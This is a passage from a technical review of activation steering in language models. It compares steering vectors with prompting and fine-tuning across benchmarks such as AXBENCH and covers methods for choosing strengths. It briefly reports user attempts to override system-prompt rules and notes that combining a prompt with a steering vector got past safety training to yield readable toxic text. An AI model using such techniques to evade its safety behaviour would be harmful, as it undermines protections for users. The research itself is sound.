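Every method that uses labelled texts must also specify which tokens' hidden states to use. Wu and colleagues use all the tokens in a text, while *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses only the last one. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that this choice can determine whether a concept appears steerable.

They reused the 512 concepts from the *Science* study, which Radhakrishnan co-led. The concepts fall into five classes: fears, places a person loves, personas, fields of expertise and moods. For each concept, they used 400 prompts that asked for the model's thoughts on a statement such as "Truth is objective". Half the prompts began with a prefix that activates the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

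Llama's chat format ends every prompt with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. By the time the model reaches these tokens it has read the whole prompt, so any of them seems a reasonable place to look for the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues extracted RFM directions from each in turn and steered Llama 3.1 8B with them. They asked the steered model five questions per concept and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers fitted. The scores, rounded to whole numbers, are the percentage of questions with a fitting answer at one or more of the strengths they tried:

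| Concepts | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 73 |
| Loved places | 77 | 7 | 20 | 23 | 78 |
| Personas | 46 | 25 | 63 | 33 | 63 |
| Expertise | 36 | 14 | 55 | 34 | 79 |
| Moods | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Average | 61 | 27 | 49 | 40 | 78 |

The earlier study used the closing marker throughout. For fears, moving two tokens back to the opening marker raises the score from 10.3% to 74.5%, with the same model, prompts and algorithm. Anyone who tested only the closing marker would wrongly conclude that the model could hardly be steered towards fears. But the opening marker is a poor choice for expertise, so no single token suits every concept.

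The last column shows the results of their solution, which uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. At each layer, they pick whichever of the four tokens puts the most attention weight on the prefix, on the assumption that this token carries the most information about the concept. This is only a heuristic, but it raised RFM's average from 49.3% to 78.2%. Difference-in-means improved slightly more, from 42.1% to 74.4%. On this benchmark, picking the right token helped far more than replacing a simple average with RFM.

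Their second change concerns the labels. A prefix about fear of snakes has an obvious bearing on the question "What is your greatest fear?" and very little on "What color is the sky?", yet ordinary training labels both prompts 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replace the 1 with the total attention that the chosen token t pays to the prefix:

y = Σⱼ A(t, j), summed over the prefix tokens j

Prompts without the prefix keep the label 0. These soft labels raised the RFM average from 78.2% to 94.8%. The researchers tried more strengths with soft labels than with ordinary ones, which gave soft labels more chances to succeed. However, trying the same range of strengths with ordinary labels barely changed their scores.

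Soft labels helped less consistently in larger models. They raised the average from 74.7% to 83.0% with Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% with Llama 3.1 70B. Tripling the training data raised the Llama 3.1 70B average to 84.3%, about the same as with ordinary labels.

They also used attention to choose which layers to steer. To account for chance, they shuffled the attention weights 500 times and ranked the layers by how often the prefix received more attention than it did in the shuffled versions. In a test on 25 concepts, steering the top-ranked layers worked much better than steering the same number of bottom-ranked ones. But the 8B model did best when they steered every layer they considered, so the ranking was more useful for avoiding bad layers than for improving on the usual practice.

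The 94.8% is a generous measure of control because it uses the best steering strength for each question, which an operator wouldn't know in advance, and because the judge checked only whether the answer fitted the concept. Wu and colleagues instead choose a strength on one half of their instructions and score it on the other. The generous measure is still suitable for testing whether a usable direction exists.

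A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that the model lacks a direction for the concept. Templeton and colleagues found that difference-in-means failed on five of their seven concepts, but they may have chosen the wrong tokens or used too few examples. Nguyen suggests that post-hoc methods search for concepts that a model may never have had. This could be true of some concepts, but it is hard to test because, after any failure, another token or layer might still have worked.

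## Does steering control text better than prompting or fine-tuning?

Steering usually doesn't control text better than prompting or fine-tuning. In comparisons on the same concepts, prompting has mostly given better control than steering, especially for narrow concepts. Steering comes close to prompting on broad properties such as tone, and it has held up better than a system prompt when users tried to override it. Fewer comparisons include fine-tuning, so its ranking is less certain.

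### The AXBENCH results

*AXBENCH*, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, covers 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. They tested two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and steered each at two layers. Each concept had 144 training examples, 72 with the concept and 72 without.

Each test of a method on a concept used ten requests from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection. The steered model answered each request at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens (roughly a paragraph). Five of the requests were used only to pick the best strength, and the other five were used for scoring. Prompted and fine-tuned models have no strength to set, so they answered each scoring request once.

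The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge's three marks, so an answer with 2, 1 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency gets

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. Since a zero on any mark reduces the overall score to zero, the lowest score an answer can otherwise get is 1, for three 1s. This makes the averages easier to interpret. If a method averages 0.165, at least 83% of its answers must have scored zero.

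Wu and colleagues' main results were as follows, with steering scores out of 2 and detection scores out of 1:

| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Steering, average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
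| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.912 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. LoReFT trains a few small matrices that edit the hidden states of the prompt, and the edit depends on what those states contain. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning too, but one could just as well call it steering, in which case steering did as well as prompting on the smaller model.

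On the larger model, prompting's score rose by half while ReFT-r1's fell slightly. Prompting probably improved because the 9B model is better at following instructions.

The averages slightly understate how well steering can perform, because an operator could choose the better of the two layers. Using the better layer raises ReFT-r1's score to 0.63 on both models and difference-in-means' scores to 0.30 and 0.32, but both methods still score lower than prompting.

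The results are weaker evidence about fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues had the resources to run full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, only on the 2B model and for 20 concepts, where it averaged 0.676. All the fine-tuned models learned from just 72 answers per concept, and a company with thousands of examples might do better.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

The detection score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. The linear probe's 0.940 means that it orders about 94 in 100 such pairs correctly. Yet when Wu and colleagues steered with the probe's direction, at least 90% of the answers must have scored zero.

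How well a method detects a concept is also a poor guide to how well it steers. Difference-in-means and the probe were equally good at detection, but difference-in-means steered more than twice as well.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation for autoencoder features. Some mainly reflect the text the model has just processed, and others mainly affect the text it generates next. To tell them apart, they multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output word vectors, which gives the 20 tokens whose scores the feature would raise most if it acted directly on the output. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens activating it most strongly that appear on this list.

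For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," and look at the next token:

output score = (1 − r/|V|) · p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the feature's list, r is that token's rank, and |V| is the vocabulary size. They subtract the unsteered model's value for the same quantity, which is close to zero.

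One feature in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature for hair has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it to a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

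A direction that detects a word well can still steer text badly, plausibly because it represents the last word rather than a topic to write about. For example, amplifying a direction that identifies "primary" may make the later layers treat "primary" as the last word, which does not naturally lead to more text about primary things.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer. Those in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both. Choosing a feature by reading the texts that activate it therefore selects for a high input score, but steering requires a high output score.

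Researchers often steer with the features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, these were not the best features for steering. Autoencoders can split one concept among several similar features, so choosing only the top-ranked features may leave out others that would have worked.

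### Did AXBENCH underrate autoencoders?

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the autoencoders' low score on the labels given to their features. The judge looks for the concept the label names, so a feature with the wrong label fails even if it steers strongly towards a different concept. A prompt written from the same label doesn't have this problem. But bad labels can't explain why difference-in-means scored only 0.239, because GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts for that method to fit the labels.

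Arad and colleagues tried to improve steering with autoencoders by discarding features with output scores below 0.1. On the 9B model, this raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the *AXBENCH* scores of 0.191 and 0.140, and call autoencoders competitive with methods that learn from labelled texts.

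Filtering accounts for only part of that improvement, since their scores were already higher before they discarded anything. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drew a new sample of requests. They also averaged the scores for each concept before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2, 0 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. *AXBENCH* takes the harmonic mean for each answer first, so both answers score zero and the average is zero. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score and often raises it.

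Filtering also removes concepts from the test. The remaining features steer better, but filtering doesn't help an operator who wants one of the discarded concepts, and the other methods' published scores cover all 500 concepts. Computing the output score takes only about six seconds per feature, so an operator can use it to rule out hopeless features before trying to steer with them.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each site, they looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag and inactive elsewhere, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored close to LoRA's result in *AXBENCH* on several of the sites, but below prompting.

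Jørgensen and Hansen also found that dropping the output score from their selection made little difference. Features chosen only because they detected a topic could steer text towards it, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp division between input and output features. One possible reason is that they counted a feature as detecting a topic only if it was active on at least 5% of a post's tokens, which would exclude many features that respond to a single word.

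However, the comparison with LoRA is too generous to steering. LoRA's score comes from the original concepts, and the Stack Exchange topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The judge also gave some answers a zero for the concept when they were plainly about it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model. They doubt that it is useful in production and see its value in checking what a feature represents.

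### Training on preferences

Zhengxuan Wu, who led the work on *AXBENCH*, then looked for a better way to train steering vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that the training objective was at fault. Earlier methods learn to make a given answer likely, whereas developers tune chat models on preferences between answers. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of answers to the same request x, one with the concept (yᶜ) and one without (y). With the vector added, training increases

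Δ = (β/|yᶜ|) log P(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) log P(y | x)

Dividing by each answer's length keeps a longer answer from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model gives yᶜ a low probability. Training also covers the reverse case, favoring y when the edit removes the direction from the hidden states. It thus trains the same vector both to amplify the concept and to suppress it.

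BiPO, an earlier preference method, measures each change against the unsteered model, so it discourages large departures from that model. This is a drawback when the aim is to get the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about programming. On the Gemma 2 models, BiPO's vectors scored an average of 0.19, compared with 0.72 for RePS's.

The next table compares RePS vectors with prompting, using the better layer where Wu, Yu and colleagues tested two:

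| Model | Prompting | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 |

Steering scored higher than prompting on the smallest model and reached 82–83% of prompting's score on the other three. The two Gemma 3 models were tested on only 100 concepts, with answers of up to 768 tokens, so their higher scores don't show that larger models are easier to control.

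Training on preferences explains only some of the progress since *AXBENCH*. Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained vectors on the ordinary objective, varying the strength at random during training and searching widely for good settings. These vectors averaged 0.65 on the Gemma 2 models. The supervised steering vectors in *AXBENCH*, trained on essentially the same objective but at a fixed strength, averaged 0.026. Varying the strength and tuning carefully apparently mattered much more than switching to preferences. The gap also means that *AXBENCH* badly underrated this kind of vector.

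Steering looks promising as an alternative to light fine-tuning. On the 27B model, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS scored 0.982 and 0.436, both well below the single vector's 1.269. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that LoRA and LoReFT might have scored higher with a more thorough search for settings.

Under ordinary conditions, prompting still suppressed concepts better than steering. When requests invited the 27B model to bring up a concept, a system prompt forbidding it scored 1.258 out of 2, and the steering vector scored 1.031. Steering did better when requests told the model to ignore its instructions. The researchers tested this with 20 concepts that a program can check, similar to the rules an operator might put in a system prompt. On the 27B model, the system prompt's score fell to 0.275, compared with 0.734 for the vector. Placing the system prompt after the request instead of before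 it lowered its score further, to 0.135.

Prompting weakened most on the larger models, which also follow a hostile user's instructions better. The vector had an advantage on all four models, at least at the better layer. In another attack, on the 12B model, the user filled a long prompt with examples of the rule being broken. Here the vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the request and about as well as one placed after it.

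This is good evidence that steering resists hostile users better than a system prompt does. But these attacks target written instructions, and a user who knew that the operator was using a steering vector might look for prompts that counteract it.

### Steering summaries

Braun and colleagues compared steering with prompting for summarising chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each steering vector was a plain difference in means, computed from 100 pairs of texts. For prompting, they added a line to the request asking the model, for example, to emphasise optimistic viewpoints or use simple language.

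When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model summarized news articles in response to a neutral request, the average sentiment of its summaries was −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for optimism raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Steering also affected topic more than prompting did, but prompting was better at making the text more complex. In larger models, the two methods were about equally strong. Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, while strong steering damaged it.

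These results agree with *AXBENCH* that prompting gains more than steering from a larger model and that strong steering makes text worse. They disagree about difference-in-means, which did poorly in *AXBENCH* but matched or beat prompting here. At least four differences between the studies could explain this:

- **Concepts:** Sentiment, topic and readability affect a whole summary. Many of the concepts in *AXBENCH* are much narrower.
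- **Training texts:** Braun and colleagues wrote pairs that differ mainly in the property they wanted to control. In *AXBENCH*, the answers with and without the concept respond to different requests, so the resulting direction also picks up differences between the requests.
- **Prompts:** A language model wrote a tailored prompt for each concept in *AXBENCH*. Braun and colleagues added short directives, and a more forceful prompt might have moved sentiment further.
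- **Scoring:** Braun and colleagues measured control and quality separately. A summary that became very cheerful and slightly incoherent would count as a success on the first measure, whereas *AXBENCH* would lower its overall score.

They also tested steering and prompting together. With Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved average sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. The effect was clearest for toxicity. Safety training had made it hard to steer the models towards toxic text without the output becoming repetitive, but a prompt asking for toxicity plus a moderate vector produced toxic summaries that were still readable.

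At the same strength, the combination can damage a summary more than steering alone, as it did when Braun and colleagues steered one of the Qwen models towards a topic. But the combination needs less strength for the same effect. They conclude that combining the methods at moderate strengths gives the best balance of control and quality.

### Broad aims and exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) directly tests whether steering depends on how specific the concept is. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts about personality, sentiment and features of language, at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, a concept might be expressing autonomy. The middle level specifies how, such as by describing choices as one's own. The most detailed level requires particular words, such as "self-authored" for autonomy or "hooray" for enthusiasm.

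They steered Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An LLM judge scored concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean. Averaging their published scores over the three models and the three subject areas gives:

| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
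| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad aims, both kinds of steering did about as well as a prompt without examples. At the middle level, Xu and colleagues' figures show only a modest gap, though they write that steering falls substantially behind. Nearly all of the drop comes with exact wording, where difference-in-means was barely better than no steering. RePS did better, but still scored less than half as much as prompting.

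Steering pushes every token in the same direction. This does no harm when the goal is an enthusiastic answer, because the whole answer can be enthusiastic. But "Hooray" should appear once, in a suitable place, and a constant push can't specify that. If the push is strong enough to produce the word, it may well produce it repeatedly. With a prompt, the user can ask for the word to appear once, where it fits.

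Xu and colleagues suggest that the same pattern helps explain prompting's lead in *AXBENCH*, whose concepts come from autoencoder features and are often very specific. It would also explain why Braun and colleagues, who tested only broad properties, had more success with difference-in-means. The explanation is convincing but probably incomplete, because the studies also differ in other ways.

### Choosing between them

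The company with the pet chatbot should use a prompt if every answer needs to give a monthly cost for food and vet's fees, because none of these experiments gives any reason to expect a vector to do this reliably. If the company wants the chatbot to sound generally thrifty, a vector could work about as well, but a prompt is easier to write and less likely to make the answers worse. Steering is more attractive when the model is small and follows instructions badly, or when the company expects users to try to override the instruction.

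Fine-tuning is harder to rank because none of the studies tested it with a large set of examples, where one would expect it to do best. Braun and colleagues and Xu and colleagues didn't test it at all. With 72 examples per concept, the fine-tuning method LoReFT matched prompting on a 2B model but did worse than prompting on a 9B model.

Combining a prompt with a vector is worth trying when the prompt alone has too little effect on a broad property. If the prompt alone already works, adding a vector can only add risk. It is still unclear whether the combination is the best method in general, because only Braun and colleagues tested it, on four properties and with simple prompts. A fairer test would optimize the prompt first, then measure whether adding a vector improves control without reducing quality.

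## How strongly should a concept be amplified?

No single steering strength works for every concept and prompt. Weak steering has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. The useful range can be narrow, and operators usually find it by trying many strengths and checking the results.

### Why the effect comes on suddenly

Part of the reason is the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Suppose a token has probability p, and steering raises its logit by δ without changing any other logit. Its new probability is

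p′ = p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ)

For a token that starts at 1%, this gives:

| Increase in logit | New probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 8 | 97% |

If a token starts with a probability of about 1%, raising its logit by 2 leaves it rare, while raising it by 6 makes the model choose it most of the time. If the logit rises in proportion to the steering strength, doubling a strength that gives the token a 36% probability raises that probability to 97%.

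Steering also acts on every token of the reply. If "tower" had a 1% chance at each position, it would appear about once in 100 tokens. Raising its logit by 4 would make it appear about 36 times, which is already far too often.

In real text, the starting probability varies between positions and between prompts. If "tower" starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, an increase of 4 raises it only to 0.5%, and an increase of 8 to 23%. The same increase can therefore be too small for one prompt and too large for another.

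These figures assume that nothing else changes, but steering at a middle layer shifts many logits at once, and the later layers can strengthen or weaken the effect. The model's output also becomes part of its input, so after it has generated "tower" a few times, another "tower" may become more likely.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the public autoencoders on Neuronpedia, he found 19 features that were clearly about the Eiffel Tower, spread over seven of the model's 32 layers. He started with the only one at layer 15, near the middle of the model. That feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

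When he added this feature's direction at strength 8 and asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure. At strength 11, it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. But when he asked for ideas for starting a business, strength 8 had no obvious effect, and strength 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

To find the best compromise, Louapre tried strengths from 0 to about 14 on 50 requests. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, graded the replies for concept, relevance and fluency on *AXBENCH*'s scales. Below 5, the replies were much like the unsteered model's. Between 5 and 10, the tower appeared more often, but relevance and fluency fell abruptly. Above 10, the tower appeared less often too, because the model was writing strings such as "E E E E E". The overall score was highest at 8.5.

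Hidden states at layer 15 have a typical length of about 15, so the best strength was slightly more than half that. Louapre concludes that a steering vector should be roughly half as long as a typical hidden state. This is a useful starting point for a search, because length is easy to measure. But the rule comes from one feature in one model, and the scores were noisy even with 50 requests at each strength. Anthropic also found a limited range of usable strengths in its experiments on social bias.

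Louapre then tested strength 8.5 on 400 new requests. The steered model averaged 1.03 out of 2 for concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency, but only 0.44 overall. The unsteered model, given a system prompt to mention the tower in every reply, scored 1.67.

The overall score is so low because the replies were uneven. An average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of them scored zero on one or more of the three measures, which the separate averages don't show. Presumably some replies never mentioned the tower, while others mentioned it constantly and were unreadable.

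Clamping the feature instead of adding its direction made the tower more prominent without reducing relevance or fluency, although Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective on Gemma models. Replies became more fluent with less randomness in sampling and a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens the model has already used. Steering eight features at once was only marginally better than steering one. Louapre suspects that the features were redundant, though his search may also have missed the best combination of strengths.

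He wanted to understand why Golden Gate Claude was so striking when autoencoder features scored so badly in *AXBENCH*. He tentatively concludes that feature steering can work with clamping and better sampling settings, but warns that the models, concepts and autoencoders were too different for a direct comparison.

The two results also measure different things. A demonstration like Golden Gate Claude needs only one feature that works, and people share its funniest replies. Many of those replies might have scored zero for relevance on a benchmark, where scores are averaged over many features and a reply earns no credit if it talks about a bridge instead of answering the question.

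Anthropic set its bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation. The same multiple would be about 48 for the Eiffel Tower feature, yet Louapre got gibberish almost every time he went above 20. This difference is harder to explain, but the multiples may not be comparable. If a feature's highest activation is small compared with the length of the hidden state, ten times that activation may still change the hidden state only moderately.

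### Which concepts are hardest to steer?

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured how much the right strength varies. They steered three small models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) towards each of 150 concepts on the same 50 requests. For each combination of model, concept and request, they tried 45 strengths with difference-in-means directions and 18 with directions from linear probes, producing 1.4 million replies.

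A language model labelled each reply as understeered if the concept was missing, oversteered if the reply no longer answered the request coherently, and successful otherwise. These labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600 replies. Fan and colleagues excluded cases where the unsteered model already expressed the concept.

As the strength rose, understeering became less common and oversteering more common, while successes first increased and then declined. The best strength differed greatly between concepts. So did the range of strengths that worked, and for some concepts a small increase was enough to go from understeering to oversteering. The choice of request also mattered, but less.

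A strength that works for one method or model may be useless for another. On two models, probe directions needed about 20 times the strength of difference-in-means directions. On the third, probe directions needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed on the other two. Differences in vector length could explain much of this, since a vector half as long needs twice the strength to have the same effect.

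Fan and colleagues divided their concepts into three groups of 50. Surface traits include emojis, punctuation style and writing in capitals. Ways of responding include asking a clarifying question or giving a warning. The most abstract group covers personas, topics and the overall framing of a reply. The success rates for difference-in-means, in per cent, were:

| Model | Surface traits | Ways of responding | Personas and topics |
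|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 21 | 20 |

The rates are low partly because they appear to include every strength tried, including those far too weak or too strong. The comparison between groups is more informative. Steering worked about half as well for surface traits as for the other two groups, and probe directions gave the same ranking on all three models.

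Emojis pose the same problem as the exact wording in Xu and colleagues' tests, because they belong in only a few places. Fan and colleagues' example of oversteering is a reply that turns into a string of emojis. But placement can't be the whole explanation, because writing in capitals affects the entire reply. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear directions capture surface traits less well.

Their results also fit an earlier finding by Tan and colleagues (2024) that steering vectors are unreliable and vary widely in effect between inputs.

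### Predicting success from the first few tokens

An operator could generate a full reply at every strength and keep the best, but this takes a lot of compute. Fan and colleagues found that the first few tokens are often enough to predict whether a strength will work. They generate up to six tokens with steering, then run the same tokens through the model without it. The differences between the two sets of hidden states show how the effect of steering has spread through the layers. A classifier uses these differences to predict whether the full reply will be understeered, oversteered or successful.

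For difference-in-means, the classifier had a macro-F1 score of about 0.72 out of 1 on concepts it had not been trained on. Macro-F1 weights the three outcomes equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The classifier caught at least 87% of oversteered replies but mistook 20–37% of successful replies for understeered ones. It relied mainly on the first two tokens, and the direction in which the hidden states had moved mattered more than how far they had moved.

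Fan and colleagues used these predictions to rank the strengths for each request, then generated full replies for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This method found a working strength in about 98% of the cases where an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. Researchers would therefore have much less text to generate, but a chatbot would still have to generate and judge several replies before answering a user, and in some cases no strength works.

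### Calculating a strength for each input

*Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Generation with Concept Activation Vectors (GCAV), a method that calculates the steering strength directly. GCAV trains a linear probe that gives each hidden state h a score of w·h + b and converts the score to a probability. The steering direction is w, rescaled to length 1.

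The operator chooses a target probability p₀, and GCAV uses the smallest push that reaches it:

α = (s₀ − b − w·h) / |w|

Here s₀ = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) is the score that corresponds to the target probability p₀. If the probability is already high enough, α is 0. To suppress a concept, GCAV uses the same formula to lower the probability to a target.

Suppose w has length 2 and the target probability is 90%, so s₀ is about 2.2. A hidden state with a score of −3 has a probability of 5% and needs a strength of (2.2 + 3) / 2 = 2.6. A hidden state with a score of 1 has a probability of 73% and needs a strength of only 0.6. Both end up with a score of about 2.2, so GCAV is a kind of clamping that doesn't change a hidden state that already meets the target.

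Zhang and colleagues tested GCAV on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in a public collection. Replies from the chat version of Llama 2 7B had an average toxicity of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Activation Addition, which uses a fixed strength, reduced this to 0.16, and the better of GCAV's two versions reduced it to 0.09. On the base model, which lacks chat training, the average fell from 0.41 to 0.40 with Activation Addition and to 0.35 with GCAV.

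GCAV's advantage over Activation Addition may come from a better direction rather than from its adaptive strength. GCAV learns its direction from about 100 pairs of prompts, while Activation Addition can use a single pair. A fairer test would compare GCAV with the same direction at a fixed strength.

Zhang and colleagues say that GCAV steers harder when a prompt is more toxic, and they found correlations between toxicity and steering strength of 0.23 and 0.15 for its two versions. The squares of these correlations show that toxicity accounts for only about 5% and 2% of the variation in strength. GCAV does adjust its strength to the prompt, but mostly in response to properties other than toxicity, the one that is supposed to justify the adjustment.

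A more basic problem is that the target is the probe's probability rather than the chance that the reply will contain the concept. A probe can detect a concept well and still provide a poor steering direction, so the reply may lack the concept even when the probe's probability reaches 90%.

### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector to a hidden state changes both the state's direction and its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) argue that operators should control the two separately.

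Adding a concept direction at the same strength can change two hidden states quite differently. For example, if two states have lengths 10 and 30 and are both at right angles to the concept direction, adding that direction at strength 10 turns the shorter state by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. The longer state turns by only 18 degrees and becomes 5% longer.

Aparin and Gaintseva instead choose γ, the cosine of the angle between the steered state and the concept direction. A cosine of 0 means a right angle, and 1 means that the two point the same way. Let r be the original length, s the concept direction, and u a direction of length 1 for everything else in the hidden state. The steered state is then

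βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)u)

where β controls the length, and β = 1 leaves it unchanged. On this scale, Louapre's best strength of 8.5 would give a hidden state of length 15 a cosine of about 0.49, assuming that it contained none of the concept beforehand.

In tests on seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, probes given only the direction of each hidden state detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well as probes given the whole state. Probes given only its length did little better than guessing. This seems to favour methods that rotate a hidden state without changing its length.

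But keeping the length fixed caused damage at large angles. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. At γ = 0.7, making the steered state 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping its length fixed, and changed their measures of steering success by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

The formula suggests that this happens because rotation shrinks everything in the hidden state other than the concept. If the state starts at right angles to the concept, rotating it to γ = 0.7 at a fixed length shrinks the rest to √(1 − 0.49), or 71% of its original size. Lengthening the state by 20% (β = 1.2) raises this to 86%. Ordinary addition to the same angle leaves the rest at 100% and makes the whole state 40% longer. When Aparin and Gaintseva adjusted the strength of addition at each token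 to reach the same large angle as pure rotation, addition was much more stable. They hypothesise that rotation leaves too little room for the information that keeps text fluent and relevant.

At γ = 0.7, a β of 1.2 always gave the lowest perplexity. That was the largest value tested, so an even longer state might have lowered perplexity further.

Setting the angle at each token removes the variation caused by differences in length, but the operator still has to choose γ and now β as well. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one layer of each model and offer no rule for choosing β in a new one. Fan and colleagues' results also make it doubtful that one γ would suit very different concepts, and three concepts are too few to settle the question.

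### Correcting the push at every layer

A thermostat measures the temperature and supplies only as much heat as the room needs. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, apply the same idea to steering. Their method, A-LQR, measures the amount of the concept in the hidden state h at each layer k, compares it with a target tₖ, and adds

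(tₖ − vₖ·h)Kₖvₖ

Here vₖ is a difference-in-means direction of length 1 for that layer. If the matrix Kₖ left vₖ unchanged, the formula would clamp the concept at every layer. Skifstad and colleagues calculate Kₖ with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool in control engineering. It estimates how an edit at one layer will affect the later ones, then balances getting close to the targets against keeping the edits small.

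The operator sets a single number, λ. The target at each layer is λ times the length of that layer's original difference-in-means vector, because hidden states differ in size across layers.

Recalculating Kₖ for every token would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues calculate it once and reuse it. This works only if a layer responds to small changes in much the same way whatever the text. On Gemma 2 2B, they found that the similarity of these responses was about 0.8 out of 1 in early and late layers, but lower in the middle layers, where researchers often prefer to steer.

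They compared A-LQR with a simpler feedback method that uses the same targets but doesn't estimate the effects on later layers. The next table shows the results of suppressing toxicity in Llama 3 8B on highly toxic prompts. Variety is the share of word pairs in the replies that are distinct, and it falls when a model repeats itself. Without steering, 39.7% of replies were toxic and variety was 0.69.

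| λ | Simple feedback: toxic replies | Variety | A-LQR: toxic replies | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.72 | 19.2% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.54 | 13.2% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 7.6% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.19 | 3.7% | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | – | – | 1.3% | 0.55 |

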